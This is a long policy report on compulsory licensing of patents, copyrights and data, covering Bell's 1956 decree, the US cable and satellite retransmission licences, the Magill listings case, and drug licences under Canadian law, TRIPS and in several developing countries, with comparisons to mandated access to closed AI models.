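| Bell | Licensing was a risk from 1949, when Bell had already applied for over 82 percent of the patents | Mostly outside the telephone business |
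| Xerox | Licensing was a risk once the case began in the early 1970s | In Xerox's own market |

The German publishers are the doubtful case, because a publisher in the 1930s might have guessed that it would lose its copyrights in another war. After the First World War, the Chemical Foundation had taken over 492 copyrights along with the patents.

As with the test kit, a licence imposed after the research is done can discourage only later projects, and only if people expect another licence. The studies mostly measure the benefits of opening inventions that already existed, which are the benefits a one-off licence is best suited to provide.

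A comparison of Bell's patents with unlicensed ones would also miss any decline in invention that affected both groups. If every American electronics company had concluded after 1956 that its patents might be the next to face compulsory licensing, and had cut its research a little, invention would have fallen around the unlicensed patents as well as around Bell's. The difference between the two groups could have stayed at 17 percent while the total fell. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale.

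Patent owners react when they see a compulsory licence coming. AT&T suggested compulsory licensing to the Justice Department in the middle of 1954. The decree freed only patents issued before its date, so later patents could still earn royalties. Watzinger and colleagues found that, from the first half of 1955, Bell's pending applications became patents more slowly than comparable ones from other companies, which suggests that Bell was holding them back. Bell was responding to about a year's notice, whereas a company under a permanent licence could decide from the start what to research and how much of it to disclose.

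IBM signed a consent decree in 1956 that required it to license its existing and future patents at reasonable rates. Langlois points out that IBM could avoid sharing its technology by making components only for its own machines. Developers of closed AI models already work in a similar way.

Baten and colleagues argue from their results that compulsory licensing can promote invention if governments can credibly promise to use it only in exceptional emergencies. Firms that expect repeated compulsory licensing may invest less.

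However, a standing licence would not necessarily do worse than a sudden one. Bell received nothing for its existing patents, whereas a permanent scheme could pay a royalty that owners knew in advance. Some owners would prefer that to an occasional confiscation. Studies of sudden licences can't settle the question. The experience of drug companies, which have faced standing licensing laws in several countries, comes closer to a test.

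The market in which licensees sell matters for a different reason. Bell lost little when an instrument maker used its patents, because the decree kept Bell out of that business anyway. In AI, a safety researcher or a hospital would usually be in the instrument maker's position. A rival developer would be closer to a Japanese copier company, and the owner would lose much more by licensing to it. The licence might also achieve nothing if the owner controlled access to customers, as Bell did. Regulators who now order search companies to share data with competing search engines face the same difficulty, since a better search engine still needs users.

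## Cable and satellite television, 1968 to 2026

Since 1978 American cable companies have had a standing compulsory licence to retransmit broadcast television programmes, at rates that the programmes' owners know in advance. Congress gave satellite companies a similar licence in 1988 and meant it to last five years, but both licences still exist. A television channel carries the work of many owners, and without such a licence a company that wanted to carry the whole channel would need permission from every one of them. This problem hardly arises with a single song or patent.

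### Why Congress made cable companies pay

An early cable system was a tall antenna with wires running to people's homes. It picked up broadcasts, including some from cities too far away for a household aerial to receive. Subscribers paid about six dollars a month. By the mid-1970s, some 3,450 systems reached 10.8 million homes, according to a 1976 House committee report reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*.

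Cable systems at first owed programme owners nothing for carrying broadcasts. In *Fortnightly* (1968) the Supreme Court held that a cable system carrying local broadcasts did not "perform" the programmes under the 1909 Copyright Act, and in *Teleprompter* (1974) it held the same for distant broadcasts. As with piano rolls, Congress could therefore create a new right subject to a compulsory licence without taking away anything the owners already had.

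Congress took years to create a compulsory licence for cable. A 1967 copyright bill died in the Senate, largely because of the dispute over cable. Meanwhile the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, protected broadcasters through its own rules. Its 1972 rules limited how many distant stations a cable system could carry, and let a local station with exclusive rights to a programme make the system black out that programme on a distant station. The U.S. Copyright Office's *The Cable and Satellite Carrier Compulsory Licenses* (1992) credits an agreement on fees between the cable industry and copyright owners with getting the Copyright Act of 1976 passed. Section 111 of the Act contains the licence.

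The House committee thought that cable systems should pay, but that it would be "impractical and unduly burdensome" to make each of them negotiate with every owner. An evening on one station might include a film, an old comedy series, a ball game and a religious programme, each with a different owner and most with music owned by someone else. If each of the 3,450 systems had needed terms from just 200 owners, the industry would have faced 690,000 negotiations. Under section 111, each system files one form and makes one payment every six months.

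A few owners could also hold out for more money. The satellite company EchoStar told the U.S. Copyright Office that the last owner to negotiate can demand an excessive price, because without a deal the channel will have a gap in its schedule. The Office discussed this "hold-up" problem in its *Section 302 Report*, a 2011 request for public comments, and asked whether other programmes could fill the gap. A compulsory licence avoids the problem because no owner can refuse.

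The committee decided to charge only for distant, non-network programmes. It found no harm from carrying local stations. Network programmes did not need a royalty either, because the networks already paid owners for a national audience. But if a cable system in Denver shows a comedy series from a Chicago station, the owner may find it harder to sell the series to a Denver station.

A cable company could pick up a station's signal with an antenna, so it needed no help from the station. Section 111 could therefore simply permit retransmission, subject to conditions. One condition protects the broadcaster's income by forbidding the cable company to cut or replace advertisements.

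In 1992 Congress considered letting broadcasters stop cable companies from carrying their signals. The Copyright Office objected that this directly conflicted with the compulsory licence. Congress passed the measure anyway later that year, so a cable company may have a copyright licence for every programme on a station and still need the station's consent under communications law. Anyone drafting a licence for AI models would have to check other laws, such as export controls, for similar vetoes.

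### What a cable system pays

The royalty is a percentage of the system's gross receipts from subscribers for service that includes broadcast stations. The U.S. Copyright Office also counts fees for equipment that subscribers need to receive those stations and for any other package they must buy first. Otherwise a company could reduce its royalty by charging almost nothing for the broadcast package and more for the equipment or the other package.

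A cable system's royalty rate under Section 111 depends on how many distant stations it carries, measured in "distant signal equivalents". An independent station counts as 1, a network affiliate or public station as a quarter, and a local station as zero. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Adjustment of Royalty Fee for Cable Compulsory License* applies the rates in the statute: 1.064 percent of gross receipts for the first equivalent, 0.701 percent for each of the next three, and 0.330 percent for each additional one.

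Suppose a large system receives $2 million in six months. It carries four stations from other cities: two independent stations, one network affiliate and one public station. These count as 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 equivalents.

| Distant signal equivalents | Rate for each | Royalty |
|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 1.064% | $21,280 |
| Remaining 1.5 | 0.701% | $21,030 |
| Total: 2.5 | | $42,310 |

The system pays about 2.1 percent of its receipts. If it dropped all four distant stations, it would still owe the minimum of 1.064 percent, or $21,280.

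Small systems pay much less, however many distant stations they carry. A system that receives $263,800 or less in six months subtracts its shortfall from its receipts and pays 0.5 percent of the result. With receipts of $200,000, the shortfall is $63,800, so the system pays 0.5 percent of $136,200, or $681. A medium-sized system pays 0.5 percent on the first $263,800 and 1 percent on anything above it. The full formula applies from $527,600. Just below that threshold, a system owes about $3,960. At the threshold, with the four distant stations from the example, it owes about $11,160, so a few new subscribers can nearly triple a growing system's fee.

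The FCC repealed its limits on distant stations and its blackout rules in 1980. In 1982 the tribunal that then set the rates sought to compensate owners for the lost protection. It set a higher rate of 3.75 percent for each equivalent that the old limits would not have allowed. If those limits would have barred one of the two independent stations in the example, that station alone would cost $75,000, and the total would rise from $42,310 to $103,290. The cable industry sometimes calls this the penalty fee. The tribunal also added a surcharge to make up for the lost blackouts, but removed most of it in 1990 after the FCC introduced new blackout rules. A small surcharge for some sports broadcasts followed in 2019.

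These royalties have kept up with prices better than the two-cent music royalty did, because they rise whenever subscribers pay more. The basic rate has also gone up, from 0.956 percent in 2000 to 1.013 percent in 2005 and 1.064 percent now. But the formula is outdated, because in 2026 a large cable system still has to work out how the FCC would have treated each of its distant stations under rules the agency repealed in 1980.

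### How the owners divide the money

The cable system's part ends when it pays the Copyright Office. The copyright owners then either agree on their shares or argue about them before the Copyright Royalty Judges, who took over this work after 2004. Eight groups claim the money, among them film and series producers, sports leagues, public television, religious broadcasters and Canadian programme owners. The Judges first divide the fund among the groups, then divide each group's share among its members in a second proceeding. The statute exempts the owners from antitrust law so they can agree on the division themselves.

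Congress gave the Judges no standard for dividing the fund. They try to estimate what each group would have earned, relative to the others, in a market without a compulsory licence. No such market exists, so the groups hire economists to model one. For the royalties of 2014 to 2017, the Judges heard 33 witnesses in 2023 and admitted more than 400 exhibits. Four of the groups relied on competing statistical estimates, and two challenged the whole approach. The Judges explain in the Copyright Royalty Board's *Distribution of Cable Royalty Funds* that they estimate only relative values. The total comes from the statutory rates and would not match what a market would have paid.

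They issued that decision in 2024, and an appeal was still pending in August 2026, twelve years after the first of the programmes aired. Earlier disputes took even longer. The Judges settled the last of the 1999 cable royalties, which religious broadcasters were disputing, in March 2015 (Copyright Royalty Board, 2015). Proceedings on the royalties for 2018 to 2021 began only in August 2024 (Copyright Royalty Board, 2024).

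Owners do get some of the money sooner. The Judges can release part of a fund if the claimants agree to return any excess. In 2016, the Judges released 60 percent of the 2014 fund. In the Allocation Phase Parties' *Motion for Partial Distribution of 2023 Cable Funds* (2026), all eight groups asked for $85.7 million, which is 40 percent of the $214.3 million fund. After a small payment to National Public Radio, they proposed to divide the main part of the fund as follows.

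| Group | Provisional share |
|---|---|
| Film and series producers | 24.8% |
| Public television | 22.3% |
| Commercial stations | 17.6% |
| Canadian programme owners | 14.5% |
| Sports leagues | 11.1% |
| Religious broadcasters | 6.3% |
| Music | 3.5% |

Undistributed royalties have accumulated. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Statement of Financing* (2025), which combines cable, satellite and a small licence for digital recording equipment, reports $184.3 million in royalties and $135.2 million in payments to owners for the year to September 2025. The Office still held $1.76 billion, more than nine years' royalties at that rate. Its *Statutory Licensing Fiduciary Assets* lists payments of only $10.4 million in the 2023 financial year.

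Collecting the royalties is cheap by comparison. The Office's operating costs in 2025 were $5.4 million, about 3 percent of the royalties it received, not counting what the owners spend on lawyers and economists. Since 2010 the law has let one independent auditor check a cable system's accounts on behalf of all the owners, whereas music publishers had to check accounts themselves under the 1909 licence.

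The licence removed most of the bargaining between cable systems and copyright owners, but left the owners to bargain with each other over a fixed sum. The resulting delay in payment does little harm to viewers, who get the programmes at once, but would matter more to a small owner who needed the income. A fund for the owners of AI training data would face the same problem with far more claimants, but mandated access to one developer's model would avoid it because there would be only one owner to pay.

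### The satellite licence that kept being renewed

By the 1980s satellites were carrying a few "superstations", such as WTBS in Atlanta, to cable systems across the country. Many rural homes had no cable but could receive the same signals with a dish. The Satellite Home Viewer Act of 1988 added section 119 to copyright law, which let satellite companies sell distant stations to these homes. The companies pay a monthly fee per subscriber for each station, instead of royalties based on the distant-signal formula. The fee now follows inflation, and the Copyright Royalty Board's *Cost of Living Adjustment to Satellite Carrier Compulsory License Royalty Rates* raised it by 2.9 percent for 2026.

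Section 119 was due to expire after five years. Congress renewed it in 1994, 1999, 2004, 2010 and 2014. Each deadline put existing viewers at risk of losing channels, which probably made renewal the easy choice. The section never lapsed, so the satellite companies had no reason to prepare for its expiry.

Each deadline did make Congress reconsider the terms, and it sometimes narrowed them. In 1999 it created a separate, permanent and royalty-free licence for carrying local stations in their own areas. In 2004 it barred satellite companies from selling distant network stations in many places where they already offered the local ones. In 2019 it made section 119 permanent but cut it back sharply. For network stations, the licence now mainly serves recreational vehicles, long-haul trucks and homes in areas that lack a local affiliate of the network. A satellite company can use the licence for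 network stations only if it carries local stations in all 210 American television markets.

The cable licence never had an expiry date, and it still depends on FCC rules from the 1970s. An expiry date in a law on access to AI models might not end the access, but it would force legislators to review the terms.

### The case for repeal

In 2008, the Copyright Office recommended ending the distant-signal licences. Broadcasting & Cable's *Copyright Office Again Recommends Phasing Out Distant Signal License* quotes the Office's conclusion that they "have served their purpose but are no longer necessary". The Office recommended repeal again in 2011, when Congress asked how it could work.

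The Office's best evidence was the growth of channels that exist only on cable and satellite. Their owners clear the rights to every programme and then sell the whole channel to cable companies in a single deal. By 2011 there were more than 500 channels, most of them without a compulsory licence. The Office suggested that broadcast stations could do the same. The 2008 review had found that cable systems carried only two or three distant stations on average, so they would not need many deals.

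The broadcasters' trade association replied that stations depend on local advertising. A Chicago station gains almost nothing from a few thousand viewers in another state, so it has little reason to buy extra rights to serve them. Private deals existed, including one for a station that cable companies carried in Rhode Island, but they were rare. The Office thought that cable and satellite companies had grown used to the compulsory licences, and that nobody would know whether the alternative worked until Congress repealed those licences. This is a problem with long-lasting licences, because they remove the reason to build the market that might replace them.

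Programme owners complained that the licences held royalties below market rates. This is plausible, because a statutory rate caps what owners can get in private deals, as the two-cent rate did in music, but nobody could measure how far below market the royalties were. According to Wiley Rein's *U.S. Copyright Office Recommends Phase-Out Approach to Repealing Statutory Licenses* (2011), a law firm's summary of the second review, the Copyright Office acknowledged that owners might not earn more without the licences.

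Defenders of the licences replied that negotiation would be expensive and that viewers could lose programmes. This argument is strongest for small rural cable systems. The small system in the example above pays $681 for six months, which would cover very little of a lawyer's time, and its subscribers may have few local stations to watch instead. The Office accepted that small operators and public stations might need special treatment.

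It proposed that Congress set a date for ending the licences, starting with those for distant stations and leaving those for local stations until later. Far more viewers depend on local stations, so this order would let Congress see how private licensing worked before putting those viewers at risk. Congress would also have to change communications law, which obliges cable companies to carry some local stations. Otherwise, a company could be required to carry a station without having the right to show its programmes. The cable licence is still in force fifteen years later.

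### Television listings

In Ireland and Britain, the dispute was over weekly television listings. In the 1980s the Irish broadcaster RTE, the BBC and ITP, which published the listings for Britain's commercial ITV network, each held copyright in their own schedules. They let newspapers print a day's programmes for free but kept the full weekly listings for their own magazines. An Irish household that wanted all the weekly listings had to buy three magazines, at about 77 Irish pounds a year. When a Dublin publisher, Magill, brought out a single guide to all the channels, all three went to court and stopped it.

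The European Commission's decision of 21 December 1988 found that ITP, the BBC and RTE had broken competition law. It ordered them to supply their weekly television listings to anyone who asked, without discrimination, and to allow publication for no more than a reasonable royalty. The European Court of Justice upheld the order in April 1995. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Court considered compulsory licensing a necessary remedy.

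An owner can normally refuse to license a copyright, even if it dominates a market. The Law Gazette, a magazine for British solicitors, explained that the Court required "exceptional circumstances" before a refusal became an abuse. It found three in *Magill*:

1. The refusal kept a new product off the market, a full weekly guide, which the broadcasters did not offer and for which there was potential consumer demand.
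2. The broadcasters had no objective justification for refusing.
3. They kept the market for weekly guides to themselves by withholding information that no competitor could do without.

The broadcasters' argument about incentives was also weak, because a broadcaster has to draw up a schedule anyway and was unlikely to produce fewer listings if it had to share them. The Law Gazette added that broadcasters had the information only because governments controlled who could run a channel. An AI developer could make a much stronger argument about its weights, which cost a great deal to produce and are the basis of its business. Its internal test results are more like the listings, at least if it would run the tests anyway.

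The *Magill* test suits a competitor with a product to sell. A safety researcher who wants to study a model might struggle to show consumer demand for a new product, and an auditor is not trying to enter a market that the developer has reserved for itself. The test is also slow, because someone must first prove that the owner dominates a market and that the circumstances are exceptional. Magill's case took more than six years from the Commission's decision to the final judgment. The EU's later data-sharing rules for large platforms instead impose duties in advance.

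In the Broadcasting Act 1990, Parliament required British broadcasters to give the titles and times of their programmes to any publisher that wanted to print them. The publisher did not have to prove dominance or abuse, and the Copyright Tribunal would set the payment if the two sides could not agree. The cable licence only gave permission, because cable operators could already receive broadcasts over the air. Publishers could not get future schedules that way, so the Act required broadcasters to supply the listings as well as permit their use. The duty took effect in 1991, four years before the European Court of Justice ruled in *Magill*.

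## Medicines, 1969 to 2026

From 1969 to 1993, companies could get licences to import patented drugs into Canada, and officials had to grant one unless they saw a good reason not to. Drug companies knew this when they planned their research. Canada is therefore a better guide to a standing compulsory licence than the wartime confiscations or the Bell decree.

### Canada's import licences

Canadian law had allowed compulsory licences for medicines since 1923, but licensees had to make the active ingredient in Canada. Few drugs sold well enough there to justify a chemical plant, and the patent office granted only 22 licences between 1935 and 1969. Parliament then let licensees import the ingredient, and by 1992 the office had granted 613.

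The royalty was nearly always 4 percent of the licensee's sales. *Pharmaceutical Price Review in Canada* traces this rate to a decision to count only the research costs from before the patent was awarded. Companies often run their most expensive trials on patients after that point, so that count left out much of what a drug cost to develop.

Canadians spent about C$1.56 billion on medicines in 1983. Without competition from licensees, the same medicines would have cost an estimated C$211 million more, or about 13.5 percent. *Regulating the price of prescription drugs in Canada* (Gorecki, 1981) found that licences and related policies often halved spending on a licensed drug. Hospitals benefited from the lower prices, but how much pharmacy customers benefited depended on the province.

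The federal government asked the economist Harry Eastman to investigate the industry. Eastman (1985) found in *Le rapport de la Commission d'enquête sur l'industrie pharmaceutique* that the multinational companies had lost only 3.1 percent of the Canadian market to generic drugs. Customers saved much more, about 12 percent, probably because generics were cheap and the multinationals cut their own prices to compete.

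Eastman recommended keeping the licences but paying owners more. New drugs would have had four years without generic competition. After that, licensees would have paid about 14 percent of their sales into a common fund, and each owner's share would have depended partly on how much research it did in Canada.

According to *Canadian patented drug prices* (2022), Parliament strengthened patents in 1987 by protecting new drugs from licensed imports for ten years, expecting this to support research in Canada. Drug companies promised to raise their Canadian research spending to 10 percent of sales. In 1993 Parliament abolished compulsory licences for medicines because the new North American trade agreement and the draft of TRIPS did not allow a special regime for them.

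Research spending rose from about 6 percent of sales in 1988 to almost 12 percent in the mid-1990s, then fell below 5 percent by the mid-2010s. The promise seems to have influenced spending more than the patents did, since the patents remained in force throughout the decline. These figures are a poor measure of invention worldwide, however, because a multinational can fund research in one country with sales in another.

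### What the trade treaty requires

TRIPS, which took effect in 1995, binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Canada's system would have failed its general rule that patent rights must not depend on the field of technology. Article 31, in the WTO's text, sets these conditions for compulsory patent licences:

- (a) Officials must consider each licence on its merits.
- (b) The applicant must first have tried for a reasonable time to get a voluntary licence. A government that waives this must inform the owner.
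- (c) The licence may cover only what its purpose requires. For semiconductor technology, the only permissible purposes are public non-commercial use and correcting anti-competitive conduct.
- (d) The licence can't be exclusive.
- (e) The licensee can transfer it only along with the part of the business that uses it.
- (f) The licensee must supply mainly the domestic market.
- (g) The authorities must be able to end the licence once the reasons for it have gone, with some protection for the licensee.
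- (h) The owner must receive "adequate remuneration", which takes into account the economic value of the licence.
- (i) A court or another independent higher authority must be able to review the grant.
- (j) The same applies to the payment.
- (k) If the licence corrects anti-competitive conduct, conditions (b) and (f) need not apply, and the payment can reflect that conduct.
- (l) If one patented invention can't be used without infringing an earlier patent, its owner can get a licence only if the newer invention is an important technical advance. The earlier owner can then demand a licence in return.

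Article 31 doesn't limit the reasons for granting a licence. An emergency only removes the duty to negotiate first, though many people believed that a licence required one. In November 2001, trade ministers confirmed in the Doha Declaration that governments can choose their own grounds. In *Colombian civil society's fight for access to affordable medicines*, López Méndez describes the Declaration as the result of pressure from developing countries.

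Article 39 of TRIPS covers trade secrets and lists no conditions for compulsory licences. It requires members to protect secret information from being obtained or used "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A licensee acting under a statute would arguably not be dishonest, so TRIPS may allow such a licence, but governments would have no agreed procedure to follow. Article 39 also protects the test data that companies submit to get new drugs and farm chemicals approved. Regulators must guard these data against unfair commercial use, and may disclose them only if disclosure is necessary to protect the public or if other safeguards prevent such use.

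The weights of a closed AI model would fall mainly under Article 39, so the detailed conditions in Article 31 would hardly apply to them.

### Exporting to countries without factories

Condition (f) caused a problem for countries without a drug industry. Such a country could grant a licence, but no local company could use it, and a foreign manufacturer producing under a compulsory licence in its own country had to sell mainly there. The ministers at Doha asked for a solution. WTO members agreed on a waiver in 2003 and made it permanent in 2017 as Article 31bis.

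The procedure has several steps:

1. The importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. Unless it is one of the least-developed countries, it must also show that it can't make enough itself. If the drug is under patent there, it must grant its own licence too.
2. The exporting country licenses a manufacturer to make that amount and no more, and the manufacturer must export all of it to the importing country.
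3. The manufacturer labels the drug as a product of this system. It should also use special packaging, colours or shapes if this is feasible and doesn't add much to the price. Before shipping, it publishes the quantities and distinguishing features on a website.
4. The owner receives one royalty, in the exporting country, based on what the drug is worth to the importing country.

In the two decades after 2003, only one medicine went through the whole procedure. The Canadian company Apotex had developed a pill combining three HIV drugs patented by several companies. Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007, and two months later Canada licensed Apotex to make 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. Apotex charged 19.5 US cents a tablet and shipped them in two batches, in 2008 and 2009.

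Apotex said it would not use the procedure again. Canadian law required it to ask every patent owner for a voluntary licence first, and each compulsory licence covered one country, a fixed quantity and two years. At 19.5 cents, the order was worth only about $3 million, which left little to pay for lawyers. Indian manufacturers also sold similar combinations at comparable prices. A bill to let one Canadian licence serve many countries passed the House of Commons in 2011, but died in the Senate when an election was called. In 2021 Bolivia notified the WTO that it wanted to import a COVID-19 vaccine from another Canadian company, Biolyse, but Canada never granted the licence.

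The rules on quantities and packaging address the risk that traders will divert cheap drugs to richer countries. In 2002 GlaxoSmithKline found that traders had taken cut-price HIV drugs it had voluntarily supplied for Africa and shipped them back to Europe. It later made the tablets for poor countries red so that customs officers could recognise them. Article 31bis requires importing countries to take reasonable steps, within their means, to prevent re-export. Other WTO members must give patent owners a legal way to stop diverted drugs.

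The European Union's crisis regulation uses similar safeguards inside Europe. Customs officers must hold any licensed goods that they suspect a licensee of exporting, and the Commission then has ten working days to decide whether the export ban covers them. When the licence ends, the Commission can make the licensee redirect or dispose of leftover stock.

These safeguards suit physical goods, which a manufacturer can count and customs can seize. Usage limits and access logs could serve the same purpose for an AI model behind an API, but not for copied weights.

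### Four countries, four royalties

Thailand granted licences on seven drugs between November 2006 and January 2008, for use in its public health service. The first was for the HIV drug efavirenz. TWN, a network of development campaigners, reported a royalty of 0.5 percent and noted that public non-commercial use required no prior negotiation. Even so, the government held more than twelve rounds of talks before licensing four cancer drugs. Thailand's Ministry of Public Health reported in *The 10 burning questions on the Government Use of Patents* (2008) that generic letrozole, a breast cancer drug, cost 6 to 7 baht a tablet, compared with 230 baht for the original. The price of a docetaxel injection fell from 25,000 baht to about 4,000, and then to 1,245 after further negotiation. The ministry would still buy from the patent holder if the patent holder's price was within 5 percent of the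 generic price.

In *Government use licenses in Thailand*, Yamabhai, Mohara and colleagues estimated that the licences would give 84,158 more patients access to the seven drugs over five years, with a net benefit of $132.4 million. Half the benefit came from efavirenz, mainly because it cost less than the alternative treatment. The total is uncertain because the researchers worked for a health ministry programme and had to assume that generic cancer drugs would soon arrive. They also found that imports took one month after the licence for efavirenz but twenty months for the heart drug clopidogrel.

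In response to the licences, the US government placed Thailand on a list of countries with serious intellectual property problems, and in July 2007 it ended duty-free treatment for Thai gold jewellery, flat-screen televisions and a type of plastic. Yamabhai and colleagues found that American imports of these products fell, but that Thailand's total exports grew. They found no effect on foreign investment. A licence on an existing product does not give a country access to the owner's later ones. Abbott, which owned one of the licensed HIV drugs, responded by withdrawing its applications to sell seven new medicines in Thailand, including a heat-resistant version of the same drug.

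Brazil issued a compulsory license for efavirenz in May 2007. Merck had charged $1.59 a tablet and offered a 30 percent discount, but Indian manufacturers charged about 45 cents. Brazil imported their version and paid Merck a royalty of 1.5 percent. The government also wanted to make the drug itself, but its laboratory did not deliver the first batch until early 2009.

India granted its first compulsory licence after joining TRIPS to Natco, a manufacturer that wanted to sell to the public. Bayer had refused Natco permission to make sorafenib, a drug for advanced kidney and liver cancer. Under Indian law, anyone can apply for a licence three years after a patent is granted, on any of three grounds: the patent holder doesn't meet the public's reasonable requirements, the price isn't reasonably affordable, or the holder doesn't work the invention in India. In March 2012 the patent office decided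 for Natco on all three. Natco could sell a month's treatment for 8,800 rupees, compared with Bayer's 280,428, and would pay a royalty of 6 percent, which an appeal tribunal later raised to 7 percent. Mallesons' *Controversial licence granted over patented cancer drug* (2012) adds that Natco had to supply the drug free to at least 600 needy patients.

In *Bayer Corporation vs. Union of India* (2014), the Bombay High Court upheld the licence. By Bayer's own figures, 8,842 Indian patients needed the drug, but the company had supplied only about 200 in 2011. Bayer pointed to a discount programme, which the court disregarded because Bayer and the patient's doctor decided who could join. The court held that, for medicines, supply is adequate only if it reaches every patient who needs the drug.

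The judges also had to decide what price was affordable without knowing what sorafenib had cost to develop. Bayer argued that the price also had to cover its failed drugs, and said it had spent about 114 billion rupees on all its research in 2010. But it would not produce accounts for sorafenib or disclose how much the US government had reimbursed under a scheme for rare diseases. The court held this against Bayer and compared the two prices on offer. Comparing prices is a practical response to an owner that keeps its costs secret, but it would favor almost any generic price, because a generic company doesn't have to pay for the research.

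The case did not lead to the many further licences Bayer had feared. Indian officials rejected later applications for the cancer drug dasatinib and the diabetes drug saxagliptin.

In April 2024 Colombia's competition and patent authority issued a compulsory licence allowing the health ministry to import or manufacture dolutegravir, a standard HIV treatment, for government use. ViiV Healthcare, which co-owned the patent with Shionogi, already let generic companies supply many poorer countries but had excluded Colombia, as EATG's *Colombia issues compulsory license to enable it to access generic HIV drug* reported. López Méndez gives ViiV's price as $1,224 per patient per year, compared with $44 for generics through the Pan American Health Organization.

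The owners objected to the royalty, among other things, and wanted a rate that reflected research costs and the drug's medical value. Schouten (2024), in *Notes on April 23, 2024 Decision by Colombia Superintendence*, explains that the authority started from a base rate of 4 percent, taken from Japanese guidelines, and arrived at 0.11 Colombian pesos per milligram. At the usual dose of 50 milligrams a day, this came to about 2,000 pesos a year, or roughly 50 US cents.

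Getting the drug to patients proved harder than obtaining the licence. The first purchase was 819,346 bottles of a combination pill for Venezuelan migrants, newly diagnosed patients and people just exposed to HIV. López Méndez, whose foundation campaigned for the licence, blames health insurers for adding administrative obstacles. The patent owners also argued in the Andean Community's court that the licence had no definite duration. The court dismissed the case on 27 April 2026, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Andean Court upholds Colombia's compulsory license for HIV treatment* (2026). The licence expired the next day. Colombia has since used similar public-interest powers for a hepatitis C treatment, according to *Colombia panorama del acceso a lenacapavir* (2026), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières.

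| Licence | Owner's price | Generic price | Royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, efavirenz (2006) | About 1,400 baht a month | Under 800 baht | 0.5% |
| Brazil, efavirenz (2007) | $1.59 a tablet | About $0.45 | 1.5% |
| India, sorafenib (2012) | 280,428 rupees a month | 8,800 rupees | 6%, then 7% |
| Colombia, dolutegravir (2024) | $1,224 a year | $44 | About 1% |

All these royalties are small because they depend on the generic price. At 7 percent, Bayer earned 616 rupees for each month of treatment Natco sold, about 0.2 percent of what Bayer charged its own patients. Bayer lost little if most of Natco's customers could never have paid its price, and the royalty from those customers was extra income. But the royalty made up almost none of the loss on each patient who would otherwise have bought from Bayer.

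### Lower prices without a licence

In October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed several people in the United States, and the government wanted a large stock of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, for which Bayer held the patent. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, the US government can use any patented invention, or let a contractor use it, without asking the owner. The owner can't get a court order to stop this and can only sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation".

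Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, pressed Bayer for a lower price while members of Congress called for generics. On 24 October Bayer agreed to supply 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, down from the $1.77 or so the government had been paying, which saved $82 million. Canada's health department had meanwhile ordered a million generic tablets from Apotex despite the patent, and then settled with Bayer.

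Bayer had good reason to agree. If the government had bought generics, Bayer would have lost the order and spent years in court over compensation. It would also have been harder to object when poorer countries licensed HIV drugs if the United States had publicly used the power.

Other patent owners have also made concessions when faced with a licence. In 2001 Roche cut the price of the HIV drug nelfinavir by 40 percent after Brazil announced a licence. Novartis first offered Thailand only limited help with its leukaemia drug imatinib, which cost about 1.3 million baht a year. After the minister signed a licence in January 2008, Novartis offered the drug free to nearly everyone in the main public insurance scheme. The ministry then replaced the licence with one that would take effect only if the free supply stopped. In Colombia, the health ministry declared imatinib to be of public interest,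 the legal step before a licence, despite objections from the Swiss government. The drug then became much cheaper.

A threat to issue a compulsory license depends on having another supplier. The Thai ministry could point to generic imatinib at 50 to 70 baht a tablet, compared with 917 for the original. A government that threatened to license a closed AI model would have no generic version, and section 1498 wouldn't force the developer to hand over the model. That limit is relevant to the demands governments made of AI developers in 2026.

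Thailand kept its compulsory licences for two HIV drugs even after the companies lowered their prices, according to KFF Health News' *Thailand Will Maintain Compulsory Licenses for Kaletra, Efavirenz* (2007).

A licence doesn't guarantee a low price either. Beall, Kuhn and Attaran (2015) examined thirty cases in *Compulsory Licensing Often Did Not Produce Lower Prices for Antiretrovirals Compared to International Procurement*. In nineteen, the licensed drug cost more than the median price paid through international buyers such as the Global Fund, especially where poor countries made the drug themselves. Colombia avoided this by using its licence to import at the international price.

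### Research incentives

Colleen Chien's *Cheap Drugs at What Price to Innovation* (2003) examined six compulsory licences on drug patents from the 1980s and 1990s. It compared the companies' patenting and other signs of research before and after each licence and found no uniform decline, though six cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Chien thought a licence was more likely to harm research if companies could predict it and it affected an important market. Most of these licences came from American competition cases that the companies could not easily have predicted.

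Later work on patents and market size supports the second condition. Kyle and McGahan (2012), in *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS*, found that patent protection in rich countries was associated with more research on the diseases common there. When developing countries introduced patents, research on the diseases most common in those countries did not increase, probably because patients there couldn't pay enough to attract it. If so, compulsory licences in those countries would discourage little research, at least on diseases that also affect people in rich countries.

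*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois and colleagues, 2015) estimated that a 10 percent larger market leads to about 2.3 percent more new drugs. Canadian customers saved about 12 percent, and Canada had about 2 percent of the world market, so owners lost at most 0.24 percent of their worldwide revenue. By this estimate, that would mean roughly 0.055 percent fewer new drugs, or about one in 1,800. If the United States, with around 45 percent of the market, had cut owners' revenue by the same 12 percent, the loss would have been about one new drug in 80. The estimate comes from a later period, but its exact size doesn't affect the ratio between the two losses.

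The industry replies that no one should judge a small country's licence in isolation. If each country reasons that its own licence makes no difference, all of them may grant licences, and the owner's revenue falls everywhere. Companies also need a few very successful drugs to pay for many failures, as Bayer argued in India, and the successful drugs are the ones governments want to license. Both points are sound, although rich countries have granted few such licences since Canada ended its scheme.

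Patients may also have to wait longer for new drugs, with Abbott's withdrawal from Thailand an extreme example. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2016) examined when 642 drugs reached 76 countries. Companies launched drugs sooner in countries with longer and stronger patents, and later in those that regulated prices.

### What vaccine makers needed besides patents

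Efavirenz and dolutegravir are small molecules. An experienced chemist can usually work out how to make such a drug and then prove that the copy contains the same substance. Vaccines are harder to copy, because small changes in the manufacturing process can change the product.

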